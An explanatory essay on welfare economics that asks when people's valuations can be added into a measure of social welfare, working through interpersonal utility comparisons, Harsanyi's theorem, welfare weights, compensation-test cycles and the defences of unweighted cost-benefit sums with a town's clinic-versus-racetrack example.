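# When can different people's valuations be added into a measure of social welfare?

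## What does it mean to add up what different people value?

Social welfare is a measure of how well a group of people is doing as a whole. Economists use such measures to judge policies that help some people at the expense of others, and often build them by adding up how much each person values a policy. People may express these values through payments, bids, votes, ratings or choices. Cost-benefit analysts add up money, election officials count ballots, and AI developers train models on many people's judgements of which output is better. Anyone who does this needs a reason to think that the total measures the good of the group. Most of the work on whether it does comes from welfare economics and from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective ranking.

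Suppose a town can afford one new building, either a clinic in its poor district or a racetrack in its rich one, and the two cost the same. The council asks every household for its willingness to pay, meaning the most it would pay for each building. In the poor district, 1,000 households would each pay $40 for the clinic and nothing for the racetrack. In the rich district, 200 households would each pay $300 for the racetrack and nothing for the clinic, because they have private doctors. The total is $40,000 for the clinic and $60,000 for the racetrack, so a council that goes by the larger total builds the racetrack.

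The example is invented, but real analyses work the same way. Manski's *What is the General Welfare?* (2025) discusses a review of criminal-justice research by Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael. They point out that willingness to pay rises with ability to pay, so an analysis of this kind would recommend moving police officers from poor neighbourhoods to wealthy ones.

The council's totals involve valuations, changes in well-being and welfare weights, which are easy to confuse. The $40 is a valuation, which expresses how much a household wants the clinic in a unit that economists call the numeraire. Here the numeraire is money, but it could also be life years or voting credits. The change in well-being is what the household's life actually gains from having a clinic nearby. A household may gain a great deal and still offer only $40 because any more would come out of its rent money. The welfare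 weight is the number by which the council multiplies a household's valuation before adding it to the others. A council that adds up raw dollars gets an unweighted sum, but it has still chosen a weight of one for every dollar, whoever holds it. Whether some other weight would be better depends on how much an extra dollar does for each household.

Whether even one person's valuations measure their well-being is open to dispute. Waldmann (2014), in *Welfare Economics*, separates utility, a number economists assign to options to describe what someone chooses, from welfare, an ethical claim about what is good for them. Someone who reliably picks chocolate over fruit gets a higher utility number for chocolate, but it doesn't follow that chocolate is good for them. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, instead use "utility" to mean well-being itself, and do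 not assume that people's preferences always agree with it. The problem of adding across people arises under either definition.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

An ordinal utility scale records only the order of a person's preferences. In Waldmann's example, someone who prefers chocolate to a banana might have a utility of 3 or 300 for the chocolate, as long as the banana's number is lower. Adding such numbers across people is therefore meaningless, because replacing the 3 with 300 changes the total even though nothing about the world has changed.

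A cardinal scale also records how large the differences are. For example, it can show that the step from the park to the clinic is bigger than the step from the racetrack to the park. Its zero and unit are still arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If *u* is a valid scale for someone, so is *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*.

The standard way to get a cardinal scale is through choices between gambles. Suppose the town has a third option, a park. Rosa, who lives in the poor district, likes the clinic best and the racetrack least, so we score these 10 and 0. We then offer her either the park for certain or a gamble that yields the clinic with probability *p* and the racetrack otherwise. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.6, the park scores 6. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) go through this construction in detail in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* and show that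 a different choice of endpoints only stretches or shifts the scale.

Edward, who lives in the rich district, has the opposite tastes. He likes the racetrack best and the clinic least, and he too values the park as much as a 60% chance of getting his best option, the racetrack.

| | Clinic | Park | Racetrack | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa's utility | 10 | 6 | 0 | |
| Edward's utility | 0 | 6 | 10 | |
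| Sum | 10 | 12 | 10 | Park |
| Sum with Edward's numbers tripled | 10 | 24 | 30 | Racetrack |
| Sum with Rosa's numbers tripled | 30 | 24 | 10 | Clinic |

All three sums describe the same two people with the same preferences, including their preferences over gambles. The sums differ only in the units used to measure each person's utility, yet each option has the largest total in one of them. If *k* is the number that multiplies Edward's utilities, the clinic has the largest sum when *k* is below 2/3, the racetrack when *k* is above 3/2, and the park in between. The council can't learn *k* from any choice that Rosa or Edward makes on their own behalf.

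If we replace each person's utility *uᵢ* with *aᵢuᵢ* + *bᵢ*, the difference between the totals for options *x* and *y* becomes Σ *aᵢ*(*uᵢ*(*x*) − *uᵢ*(*y*)). The constants *bᵢ* cancel, so the ranking doesn't change if people's scales have different zeros. The multipliers *aᵢ* remain, and in general the ranking is preserved only if they are the same for everyone. A sum therefore needs what theorists call unit comparability, meaning that gains and losses must be comparable across people but levels need not be. The council needs to know whether the clinic would do more for Rosa than the racetrack would do for Edward, but not whether she is worse off than he is overall.

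Using the same 0 to 10 range for both people, as the first sum in the table does, is a decision about units, even though it may look neutral. It treats the gap between best and worst as equally important in the two lives, which is hard to believe if the clinic would treat Rosa's diabetes and the racetrack would give Edward somewhere to go on Saturdays.

Measuring each person's utility more precisely does not solve this problem, because it does not show how one person's scale relates to another's. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no satisfactory rule can derive a social ranking from ordinal utilities that cannot be compared across people. As Blackorby and Bossert recount, Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the same is true of cardinal utilities if they cannot be compared across people either.

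### Robbins's objection and the replies

Many economists have held that this information does not exist, at least not as a matter of science. *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (Robbins, 1932) is the classic statement of this view. Most English economists of the time reasoned that people value a further unit of income less the more they have, so a pound means less to the rich than to the poor, and moving money from rich to poor raises total utility, provided production does not suffer. Robbins accepted that each person values further units less, but denied that this implies anything about how one person's valuation compares with another's.

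Robbins considers what evidence could settle a disagreement. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A, or offer him both and watch which he chooses. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking won't settle it, because A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction. A blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction, and A can't observe B's mind by introspection. Robbins also argues that economics doesn't need the comparison. The theory of exchange requires only that a buyer can rank a loaf of bread against the other things sixpence would buy, and it never compares the buyer's satisfaction with the baker's.

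People compare one another's satisfaction every day, but they make different assumptions when they do, and Robbins took this as a sign that the assumptions were conventions. Western democracies, he wrote, agree to assume for purposes of public finance that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. If a visitor from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, we could not refute him, though we could call his view hateful. Robbins concluded that the comparison is "essentially normative". He added that even a proven rise in total satisfaction would not show that anyone ought to bring it about.

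The objection also applies to the case for the racetrack, because a council that adds up raw dollars is comparing Rosa with Edward by counting a dollar the same for both. Robbins was just as firm that a market equilibrium satisfies demand given the resources people start with, and he saw no ethical approval in that ("Equilibrium is just equilibrium"). His argument leaves intact the rule that a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, usually called the Pareto principle after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. That rule does not settle the choice between the clinic and the racetrack, or between most policies that governments argue about. Manski cites the economist Clifford Hildreth's 1953 remark that once economists want to go further than this, the question is which comparisons between people they are willing to make.

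One reply is to make the comparison openly as a value judgement, and Robbins himself came close to this. *Interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Hammond, 1991) reprints a 1938 passage in which he still places the assumption of equality outside economic science and says its justification is "more ethical than scientific". But he agrees that it is fitting to make such assumptions and for economists to work out what follows. On this view, the council may weigh Rosa's gain against Edward's, provided it does not present the result as a measurement.

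The economist John Harsanyi thought Robbins had conceded too much. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) argued that if two people show no observable difference, it is logically possible that they differ in their capacity for satisfaction, but supposing so violates inductive logic. If they do differ in some way, such as sex, but there is no evidence that this affects their capacity for satisfaction, he considered the supposition still unwarranted, though he granted that the case against it is weaker. The weaker case covers the caste example, as well as Rosa and Edward, who differ in income and much else. Harsanyi's argument seems strong enough to put the burden of proof on the visitor, but not to fix an exact rate of exchange between two people's satisfactions.

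The council may not need an exact rate. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, imagines Zara, who is healthy, comfortable and safe along with her family and friends, and Juan, who is suffering in a concentration camp with his family and friends. Few people would hesitate to say that Zara is better off. If the two lived in roughly equal conditions, the comparison might be impossible, so Pivato's model ranks some pairs of people and leaves others unranked. He shows that even such crude comparisons rank social outcomes much more fully than the Pareto principle does, and he suggests that they are enough for many policy questions, such as whether to spend public money on emergency medical care. In the table above, for example, the clinic has the largest sum whenever *k* is below one half, so a council confident that *k* is in that range does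 not need its exact value.

Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, goes further and defends full cardinal comparisons. He draws on the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest change that a person can notice. Such increments could serve as a common unit, but someone still has to decide that one person's increment counts as much as another's. Robbins's narrower claim therefore looks right insofar as choices alone do not settle the comparison, but it gives no reason to prefer a method that makes the comparison implicitly.

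### Harsanyi's theorem

Even if people's gains can be compared, we need a reason to add them rather than, say, multiply them or look only at the worst-off person. The best-known reason comes from the same 1955 article, in which Harsanyi proved from premises many economists already accepted that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

The premises concern prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Harsanyi assumes that every individual ranks prospects as expected utility theory requires. The ranking covers every pair of prospects and is consistent; mixing the same third possibility into two prospects does not change which is better; and no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability cannot offset it. He assumes that the ranking from society's standpoint meets the same requirements. And he links the two with a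 version of the Pareto principle, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state as follows: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (Harsanyi's original version covered only cases where everyone is indifferent, and he noted that it takes a further postulate to rule out negative weights.) It follows that one prospect is better than another exactly when it has the higher expected value of

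*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *wₙuₙ*

where *uᵢ* is the utility of person *i* and *wᵢ* is a fixed weight.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example about fruit to show why utilities are added. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. Society's scale assigns 1 to bananas for both and 0 to coconuts for both. Let *w* be the score when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and *v* the score when Ann gets a coconut and Bob a banana. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise, so an apple has utility *a* for her. If Bob gets a coconut in any case, the choice affects only Ann, so society must share her indifference, and an apple for Ann with a coconut for Bob scores *aw*. By the same reasoning, if a strawberry has utility *s* for Bob, then a strawberry for him with a coconut for Ann scores *sv*.

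In one coin toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chance of each fruit in both tosses, so by the Pareto premise the tosses are equally good. If *x* is the score when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry, then ½*x* = ½*aw* + ½*sv*, so *x* = *aw* + *sv*.

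An egalitarian may also reject this step. The first toss leaves Ann and Bob both lucky or both unlucky, while the second always leaves one worse off than the other, yet under the Pareto premise society must be indifferent between the two tosses. Some philosophers therefore accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but reject it when they are risky. Others reject expected utility theory as a standard for society because they think tossing a coin for a good that only one person can have is fairer than simply giving it to either person.

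Those who accept the premises still have to find the weights. In the proof, *w* and *v* are the values society places on giving one person the best and the other the worst, and Ann's and Bob's preferences don't determine them. Rosa's and Edward's preferences don't determine their weights either. If their weights add up to one, the clinic is best when Rosa's weight is above 0.6, the racetrack when it is below 0.4, and the park in between. Each of these choices satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. He wrote in a note that the postulates do not stop value judgements from influencing the relative weights, except so far as comparisons of utility have an objective basis.

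The premises do rule out giving a person's valuations a weight that changes from one option to the next. A commenter on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about an AI that would act on everyone's combined preferences, gave an example. A woman values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, and a man values them at 100 and 150. Suppose we double her valuation for breast cancer and his for prostate cancer, because those are the diseases that mainly concern them. Prostate cancer then wins by 210 to 180, although both people would rather cure breast cancer.

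Writers sometimes drop the weights and present the theorem as a plain sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that this is allowed because the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so one can choose units that already include the weights. The plain sum therefore doesn't show that people count equally. Showing that requires a further premise. Blackorby and Bossert use anonymity, under which swapping any two people's utilities leaves the outcome equally good. Anonymity works as intended only if a utility of 6 means the same thing in Rosa's life as in Edward's, so it presupposes comparable scales. Harsanyi instead asked what someone would prefer if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the society, with that person's tastes and circumstances. They would maximise average utility, and would have to compare people's utilities to do it. The philosopher John Broome reverses the dependence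 of weights on comparisons. According to Nebel's comment on an online introduction to the theorem, Broome holds that to judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another is already to compare their well-being.

It is also unclear what the theorem adds up, because its utilities come from choices between gambles, which depend on how people feel about risk as well as on how much each outcome would benefit them. Partly for this reason, Sen held that Harsanyi's results had little to do with utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) examine this criticism. Harsanyi himself said that the theorem yields less philosophically interesting information about morality than his argument from the impartial judge, and that its advantage is its weak assumptions (quoted in Mongin 1994).

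### Equal budgets and equal access to alternatives

The town council is in a worse position than Harsanyi's theorist because it has dollar figures instead of utilities and no agreed weights. It can add the figures as they stand only if something about the residents' situation makes one person's dollar comparable with another's.

Robbins's description of the Western convention suggests what that might be. The convention was to assume that people get equal satisfaction from "equal incomes in similar circumstances", but the town's households have neither equal incomes nor similar circumstances. They differ in their budgets, meaning the amount of the numeraire each person has to express valuations with. They also differ in their access to alternatives, meaning which options a person can get and on what terms, including what they would fall back on without the thing being valued. Edward's neighbours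 offer nothing for the clinic because they have private doctors. If the town ran a free bus to a good hospital, the poor district's $40 would fall too, though its residents would care about their health as much as before.

Even if everyone had equal budgets and equal access to alternatives, the council would still be assuming that people have a similar capacity for well-being, and only the ethical and inductive arguments above support that assumption. But an institution can observe budgets and access, and sometimes change them. Equal budgets are meant to ensure that giving up one unit of the numeraire is about the same sacrifice for everyone. Equal access is meant to ensure that people value an option against the same fallback, and with the same other uses for the numeraire, so that a larger figure reflects a larger stake in the option itself.

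## When does a sum of willingness to pay measure social welfare?

The council's dollar totals track the town's welfare only if a dollar represents the same amount of good in every household that offers one. To find out when this holds, economists start with a social welfare function, which combines everyone's well-being into one measure of how good a situation is, and work out how a small project changes that measure. Fleurbaey and Hammitt do this for people whose lives have two dimensions in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights* (2024).

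### The welfare-weight formula

Let *aᵢ* be person *i*'s money and *bᵢ* everything else that makes her life go well, such as health, clean air and a clinic nearby. Her well-being is *Uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *bᵢ*), on a scale that allows comparison with other people's, and social welfare is *W*(*U*₁, …, *Uₙ*). A small project changes her money by d*aᵢ* and the rest by d*bᵢ*, so her well-being changes by

d*Uᵢ* = (∂*Uᵢ*/∂*aᵢ*) d*aᵢ* + (∂*Uᵢ*/∂*bᵢ*) d*bᵢ*

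Here ∂*Uᵢ*/∂*aᵢ* is her marginal utility of money, the gain in well-being from one more dollar, and ∂*Uᵢ*/∂*bᵢ* is the gain from one more unit of everything else.

Her willingness to pay, WTP*ᵢ*, is the payment that would leave her exactly as well off as she was before the project. The payment lowers her well-being by (∂*Uᵢ*/∂*aᵢ*) WTP*ᵢ*, and this must cancel the change d*Uᵢ*. So

d*Uᵢ* = (∂*Uᵢ*/∂*aᵢ*) WTP*ᵢ*

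If the project harms her, WTP*ᵢ* is negative, and its size is the compensation she would need. Social welfare changes by the sum of everyone's changes in well-being, each multiplied by ∂*W*/∂*Uᵢ*, the amount by which *W* rises when person *i* gains one unit of well-being. Substituting gives

d*W* = Σ (∂*W*/∂*Uᵢ*)(∂*Uᵢ*/∂*aᵢ*) WTP*ᵢ*

The product in front of WTP*ᵢ* is person *i*'s welfare weight. The formula is exact for very small changes. For larger changes, Fleurbaey and Hammitt treat it as an approximation, with weights estimated near the situation before or after the project, or as an average of the two.

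In *Project Evaluation with Democratic Decision-making*, Nyborg (2014) compares the marginal utility of money to an exchange rate. A Norwegian needs the rate between kroner and dollars to compare Norwegian prices with American ones, but not to compare prices within Norway. Similarly, Rosa's willingness to pay is enough to rank projects from her point of view, because her marginal utility of money multiplies all her valuations equally. To add her valuations to Edward's, the council needs to know how much an extra dollar increases each person's utility.

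The other part of the weight, ∂*W*/∂*Uᵢ*, is an ethical judgement. It equals one for everyone if *W* is the plain total of well-being, as utilitarians hold, and it is larger for people who are worse off if *W* gives them priority. Comparing the marginal utility of money across people requires choosing a measure of well-being that makes them comparable, although this part of the weight looks more like a matter of fact. Fleurbaey and Hammitt conclude that no set of weights is free of value judgements.

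Suppose a dollar in the town's poor district has *g* times the weight of a dollar in the rich one. The weighted total is then 40,000*g* for the clinic and 60,000 for the racetrack, so the clinic is better if *g* is above 1.5. The council can still report its results in dollars. Hammond (1994), in *Money Metric Measures of Individual and Social Welfare Allowing for Environmental Externalities*, divides each person's weight by the sum of everyone's weights. The weighted total then equals the uniform payment to every person that would do as much good as the project. If *g* were 3, for example, the clinic would do as much good as giving each of the 1,200 households $37.50, and the racetrack as much as giving each $18.75.

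### When every dollar has the same weight

The unweighted sum is a reliable guide to small projects only if (∂*W*/∂*Uᵢ*)(∂*Uᵢ*/∂*aᵢ*) is the same for everyone. If it differs between two people, the sum and the change in *W* will have opposite signs for some project. Each factor can differ between people as long as the differences offset each other.

One way to get equal weights is to suppose that well-being is linear in money, so that *Uᵢ* = *aᵢ* + *v*(*bᵢ*), and that *W* is the plain total. An extra dollar then adds one unit to anyone's well-being, rich or poor. Economists call such utility quasi-linear. This assumption is convenient for studying the price of bread, since spending on bread is a small part of anyone's income, but it is much less plausible when some people have trouble paying the rent.

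Fleurbaey and Hammitt show that this is essentially the only case in which the weights are equal under every distribution of money. They take a welfare function of the form *W* = Σ *φ*(*Uᵢ*), where *φ* is increasing and concave, so that a gain in well-being counts for no less when it goes to someone worse off. Person *i*'s weight is then *φ*′(*Uᵢ*)(∂*Uᵢ*/∂*aᵢ*), which is the rate at which *φ*(*Uᵢ*) rises with her money. Suppose this rate equals the same constant *k* for everyone at every level of money. Adding it up from zero dollars to *aᵢ* dollars gives

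*φ*(*Uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *bᵢ*)) = *kaᵢ* + *v*(*bᵢ*)

where *v*(*bᵢ*) is the value of *φ*(*Uᵢ*) when she has no money. Social welfare is therefore *k* times the total amount of money, plus a term that depends only on the *b*'s. Moving a dollar from anyone to anyone else never changes it, so a town in which one household holds all the money is as good as one that shares it equally, provided the *b*'s are the same. The result also rules out diminishing marginal utility of money. If *φ* is concave, the equation can hold only if each further dollar adds at least as much to a person's well-being as the last. Anyone who thinks that a dollar does more for the poor and that society should not care less about their well-being has to give up equal weights as a general rule.

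The weights can still be equal under one particular distribution of money. Suppose a government can move money between people at no cost and has already done so in the way that maximises *W*. If a dollar still had a higher weight for Rosa than for Edward, moving one from him to her would raise *W*, so *W* would not have been at its maximum. The weights must therefore all be equal, and a small project's effect on the distribution of money makes almost no difference to welfare.

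Some textbooks use this argument to justify the unweighted sum. Nyborg points out that equal weights require ∂*W*/∂*Uᵢ* to be proportional to 1/(∂*Uᵢ*/∂*aᵢ*). If the marginal utility of money falls as income rises, anyone who calls the present unequal distribution optimal is therefore saying that a given gain in well-being matters more when it goes to a rich person. Few people who use the unweighted sum would defend that view, and it is not utilitarian, although many suppose that adding up dollars is. Nyborg adds that legislators in a democracy disagree about which distribution is best, so even if the assumption fits one legislator's views, it won't fit the others'.

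She gives an example in which nobody intends to redistribute anything. A government has to run a power line through one of two recreation areas. The areas have the same number of visitors, with the same preferences, and the line would do the same damage to either, but the visitors to area A have higher incomes. Each person's well-being is *u*(money) + *z*(environment), and *u* rises more slowly as money increases, so the visitors to A would pay more to keep their area intact. A government that follows the unweighted sum therefore builds through B, although the loss of well-being would have been the same in either place.

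Economists sometimes propose a different numeraire, such as years of healthy life, to avoid this bias. In a weighted sum, the choice of numeraire makes no difference in principle, because switching from dollars to life years changes both everyone's willingness to pay and the marginal utility of the numeraire, and the two changes cancel. In an unweighted sum, changing the numeraire amounts to changing the weights. If people's willingness to pay for a year of life is proportional to their income, adding up life years gives the same ranking as adding up dollars with weights inversely proportional to income. But Fleurbaey and Hammitt note that a plain sum of life years is the same for one long life and one short life as for two lives of medium length. The argument from an optimal distribution doesn't help much here, because governments don't redistribute life years directly and there is no reason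 to think their distribution is optimal.

Equal weights also follow from equality between people, even if utility isn't linear. Suppose *W* is impartial between people, and everyone has the same utility function, the same *a* and the same *b*. Everyone is then equally well off, so *W* gives everyone's gains the same importance. A dollar also adds the same amount to each person's well-being, because the same function has the same slope at the same point. Equal budgets give people the same *a*, and equal access to alternatives helps give them the same *b*.

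Equal money is not generally enough for a sum of willingness to pay to measure social welfare. If well-being is *a* × *b*, where *a* is money, a dollar adds *b* units to it. A dollar then adds four times as much to the well-being of someone with a *b* of 4 as to that of someone with a *b* of 1, even if they have the same amount of money. In Nyborg's example, money and environment enter separately, so the environment doesn't affect the marginal utility of money, and a utilitarian would need only equal money. Someone who gives priority to the worse off would still want *b* to be equal, because a person with less of it is worse off even if her money is the same.

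### Treating many consumers as one

Economists often avoid the question of weights by analysing a whole market as if a single consumer did all the buying. W. M. Gorman worked out in the 1950s when this is legitimate. Total demand must depend only on prices and total income, and not on who has the income. For that to be true at every distribution, each person's well-being as a function of prices *p* and income *m* must have a representation of the form

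*Vᵢ*(*p*, *m*) = *Aᵢ*(*p*) + *B*(*p*)*m*

in which *Aᵢ* may differ from person to person but *B* may not. As a result, everyone spends an extra dollar in the same way. If a poor household would put 40 cents of it towards food, so would a rich one. Actual households don't behave like this. Even the weaker requirement that each household's spending on every good follow a straight line as its income grows is what Schlee and Khan (2020), in *Money-Metrics in Applied Welfare Analysis*, call a knife-edge condition and empirically implausible.

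Gorman's formula describes how people spend, and many different well-being functions fit the same spending. So although an extra dollar adds *B*(*p*) for everyone in the formula, it need not add the same amount to everyone's well-being. Suppose every household spends 30% of its budget on food and 70% on housing, whatever its income. Gorman's condition holds, and an economist can predict demand from total income alone. The households would buy the same things whether their well-being rose in proportion to income or in proportion to the logarithm of income, but under the logarithm an extra dollar adds ten times as much well-being to a household with a tenth of the income. A single consumer that accurately models the town's purchases may therefore still be a poor measure of its welfare.

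### Compensation tests and decision cycles

In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge policies without comparing people's well-being, which appealed to economists who had accepted Robbins's objection. In Kaldor's test, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. In Hicks's test, a change is an improvement if the losers could not pay the winners enough to give it up. Neither test requires anyone to make the payments.

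If the winners would pay more in total than the losers would need as compensation, transfers could leave everyone better off, so Kaldor's test is closely linked to the unweighted sum. The full test is more complicated because transfers may change prices. Although the test avoids comparing people, it still involves a choice of weights, since Hendren (2020) points out that the Kaldor-Hicks test is mathematically equivalent to giving everyone a welfare weight of one.

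The sum can also give contradictory results, even when everyone affected has the same preferences. Suppose Vera and Tom work for the same employer, and each one's well-being is weekly pay in hundreds of dollars multiplied by days off. Vera's job is (2, 4), meaning $200 a week and four days off, so her well-being is 8. Tom's is (10, 1), so his is 10. The employer considers swapping their jobs.

After the swap, Vera would have (10, 1). She could pay 2 and be as well off as before, since 8 × 1 = 8. Tom would have (2, 4) and would need to receive 0.5 to be as well off as before, since 2.5 × 4 = 10. The sum is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the swap passes. But Tom is now in Vera's old position and she is in his, so swapping back also produces a sum of 1.5. After both swaps, the employer would have recorded two improvements worth $300 a week in total, even though both people would be back where they started.

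Welfare weights remove the contradiction. An extra unit of pay adds 1 to the well-being of someone with one day off and 4 to that of someone with four. Multiplying each person's valuation by their marginal utility of money after the swap gives 1 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0, which is correct because total well-being is 18 with or without the swap. A fixed weight for each person would not be enough. If Vera's dollars always counted *g* times as much as Tom's, both swaps would still pass for any *g* between ¼ and 4. Fleurbaey and Hammitt conclude more generally that a person's weight has to change with her circumstances.

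Hicks's test gives the opposite result but is also inconsistent. Before the swap, Tom would pay up to 2 to keep his post, and Vera would accept 0.5 to stay in hers. He could therefore pay her to call it off, so the swap fails the test. The swap back fails too. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky responded to such reversals by requiring a change to pass both tests. Under this rule, neither swap counts as an improvement. The rule prevents cycles between two situations, but not longer ones. Fleurbaey and Hammitt construct a cycle of three situations, involving two people with the same preferences, in which every step passes both tests. A four-step cycle is easy to check with the same well-being function as before.

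| Step | Vera | Tom | Sum, Kaldor | Sum, Hicks | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (10, 1) | (10, 1) | | | 20 |
| Vera's pay falls by 3, Tom's rises by 4 | (7, 1) | (14, 1) | +1 | +1 | 21 |
| Tom takes a post with more days off | (7, 1) | (4, 4) | +0.5 | +2 | 23 |
| Vera's pay rises by 3, Tom's falls by 2 | (10, 1) | (2, 4) | +1 | +1 | 18 |
| Tom takes a post with higher pay | (10, 1) | (10, 1) | +2 | +0.5 | 20 |

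Every step has a positive sum under both tests, yet the last step returns everyone to the start. The problem arises at the third step, where Tom loses only 2 in pay but, because he has four days off by then, loses 8 in well-being while Vera gains 3. The unweighted sum counts a unit of pay the same before and after Tom changes posts, although the change makes it four times as valuable to him.

These cycles arise in sequences of decisions. The employer gets a consistent ranking if it compares several plans once, from a fixed starting point, using the sums from Hicks's test. Fleurbaey and Hammitt credit this observation to Stephen Coate. The ranking may still be unfair to people with little money. An analyst also cannot avoid cycles by choosing whatever weights seem fair in each situation. Sher (2021) studies a proposal to judge tax reforms with weights that express ethical concerns directly,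 rather than deriving them from an overall welfare function, and argues that the resulting comparisons are inconsistent whenever the weights are not of a utilitarian kind.

### The case for counting every dollar the same

The economist Arnold Harberger is the best-known defender of the unweighted sum. Harberger (2008), in *Introduction to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, rests the method on three postulates: measure benefits by what people will pay, measure costs by what people need to be paid to supply something, and add the two up regardless of who gains or loses. He knows that nearly everyone thinks an extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. But he thinks economists can measure efficiency well and should report it, leaving the authorities to judge whether a policy's other merits justify its cost. For example, an economist can say that a slum-clearance project has an efficiency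 cost of $50 million without claiming that the project is bad.

Harberger also thinks that people who like distributional weights would dislike their consequences. In one of his examples, a project brings benefits of 500 to people with a weight of 1.5 and costs of 1,000 to people with a weight of 0.5. The weighted benefits are 750 and the weighted costs are 500, so an analyst who uses the weights must recommend a project whose costs are twice its benefits. If the government could instead tax the losers 1,000 and lose a third of it in the transfer, the gainers would receive about 667 in cash, which is better for them than the project and no worse for the losers. Weights close together, such as 0.9 and 1.1, would avoid these results, but they would also lead to very little redistribution.

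I think the example makes a good case for comparing every redistributive project with a cash transfer.

 It is a weaker case against weights, because the comparison matters only if the government would actually make the transfer.

The most developed argument for leaving redistribution to taxes comes from a literature that the legal economist Louis Kaplow brought together in a 2008 book. The idea is to pair each project with a change in the income tax that cancels its effect on distribution. Suppose the council builds the racetrack, taxes each of the 200 rich households $250, and uses the $50,000 to pay each of the 1,000 poor households $50. The racetrack is worth $300 to each rich household, so every household, rich or poor, ends up $50 ahead. The tax rises with income only as fast as the benefit does, so the reward for earning more stays the same. If the council built the clinic instead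 and shared out its value in the same way, every household would gain about $33. With the tax change, the project with the larger unweighted sum is better for everybody, whatever the welfare weights.

The argument depends on the tax change taking place. Nyborg imagines a member of parliament who has to vote on a project when the tax system is not on the agenda. By the time taxes come up, she may have lost her seat, or she may fail to find a majority for the compensation she wants. If she always votes for the option with the larger sum of willingness to pay and the compensation never comes, she may contribute to a steady fall in welfare as she judges it. Sen (2000), in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, makes the same objection to compensation tests in general, which he calls "either redundant or unconvincing". The test is redundant if the winners do compensate the losers, because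 everyone is then better off, and unconvincing if they don't, because the losers have little reason to care that they could have been compensated.

The argument also requires people with the same income to gain about equally, because an income tax can't compensate them differently. Fleurbaey and Hammitt report that the positive results cover only policies that shift benefits between income groups, not between people who differ in other ways. A $50 payment may more than make up for the missing clinic in an average poor household, but not for Rosa if she needs regular treatment for her diabetes. The tax office can't pay her more for this reason, because it has no record of her illness.

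Transfers are also costly, and accounting for this cost changes the weights. Hendren (2019), in *Efficient Welfare Weights*, assumes that hypothetical compensation has to go through the real tax system. He weights each income group in proportion to the government's cost of giving that group one more dollar, and estimates these costs from US tax returns for 2012. A dollar costs more to deliver to the poor than to the rich, because tax cuts at the top tend to raise incomes, which returns some of the money to the government, whereas transfers at the bottom can cost the government more than the amount transferred. A project that benefits the poor directly spares the government the more expensive transfer, so its benefits should count for more. Even an analyst who cares only about efficiency therefore has a reason to use unequal weights.

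Another defence is that gains and losses average out, even without compensation. If the council decides on hundreds of projects and each household is as likely to win as to lose, always picking the larger sum should leave nearly everyone ahead in the long run. This is reasonable when winning is unrelated to income, as when the council chooses which of two similar streets to repave first. It fails when valuations rise with income, because the same households then tend to win repeatedly, and the next power line would also go through the area with the poorer visitors.

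An analyst can sometimes show, without choosing particular weights, that the unweighted sum has the same sign as the change in social welfare. Willig and Bailey find that a policy raises social welfare if its total benefits exceed its total costs and the ratio of benefits to costs falls from each income class to the next richer one. The classes that gain are then poorer than the classes that lose, so any weights that fall with income make the gains count for more relative to the losses. The racetrack fails the second condition if everyone shares its cost, since all its benefits go to the rich district.

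The defences therefore apply to many decisions, but each depends on facts about taxes or about who gains that are not included in the sum. Nyborg suggests reporting the unweighted figure as the population's total net willingness to pay, not as a measure of welfare or efficiency. Sen also grants the figure some use, since giving someone B when she would pay far more for A is wasteful whatever one thinks about distribution.

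### The weights behind a competitive market

Markets also combine people's valuations, and we can work out which weights would lead a planner to the same result. The economist Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities under standard assumptions. These include concave utility functions, which rule out increasing marginal utility, and production without economies of scale.

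The reason is easiest to see when people only trade what they already have. In equilibrium, each person buys a good until the utility of one more unit equals its price times her marginal utility of money, *μᵢ*. If she got more utility than that from a unit, she would buy more. So for every good she buys,

∂*uᵢ*/∂*x* = *μᵢp*

A planner who maximises Σ *λᵢuᵢ* with the same total resources must equalise *λᵢ*(∂*uᵢ*/∂*x*), the weighted utility of one more unit of the good, across the people who consume it. Setting *λᵢ* = 1/*μᵢ* makes this equal to the price *p* for all of them, so the planner would leave the market's allocation as it is. These weights, called Negishi weights, are highest for the people who gain the least utility from an extra dollar.

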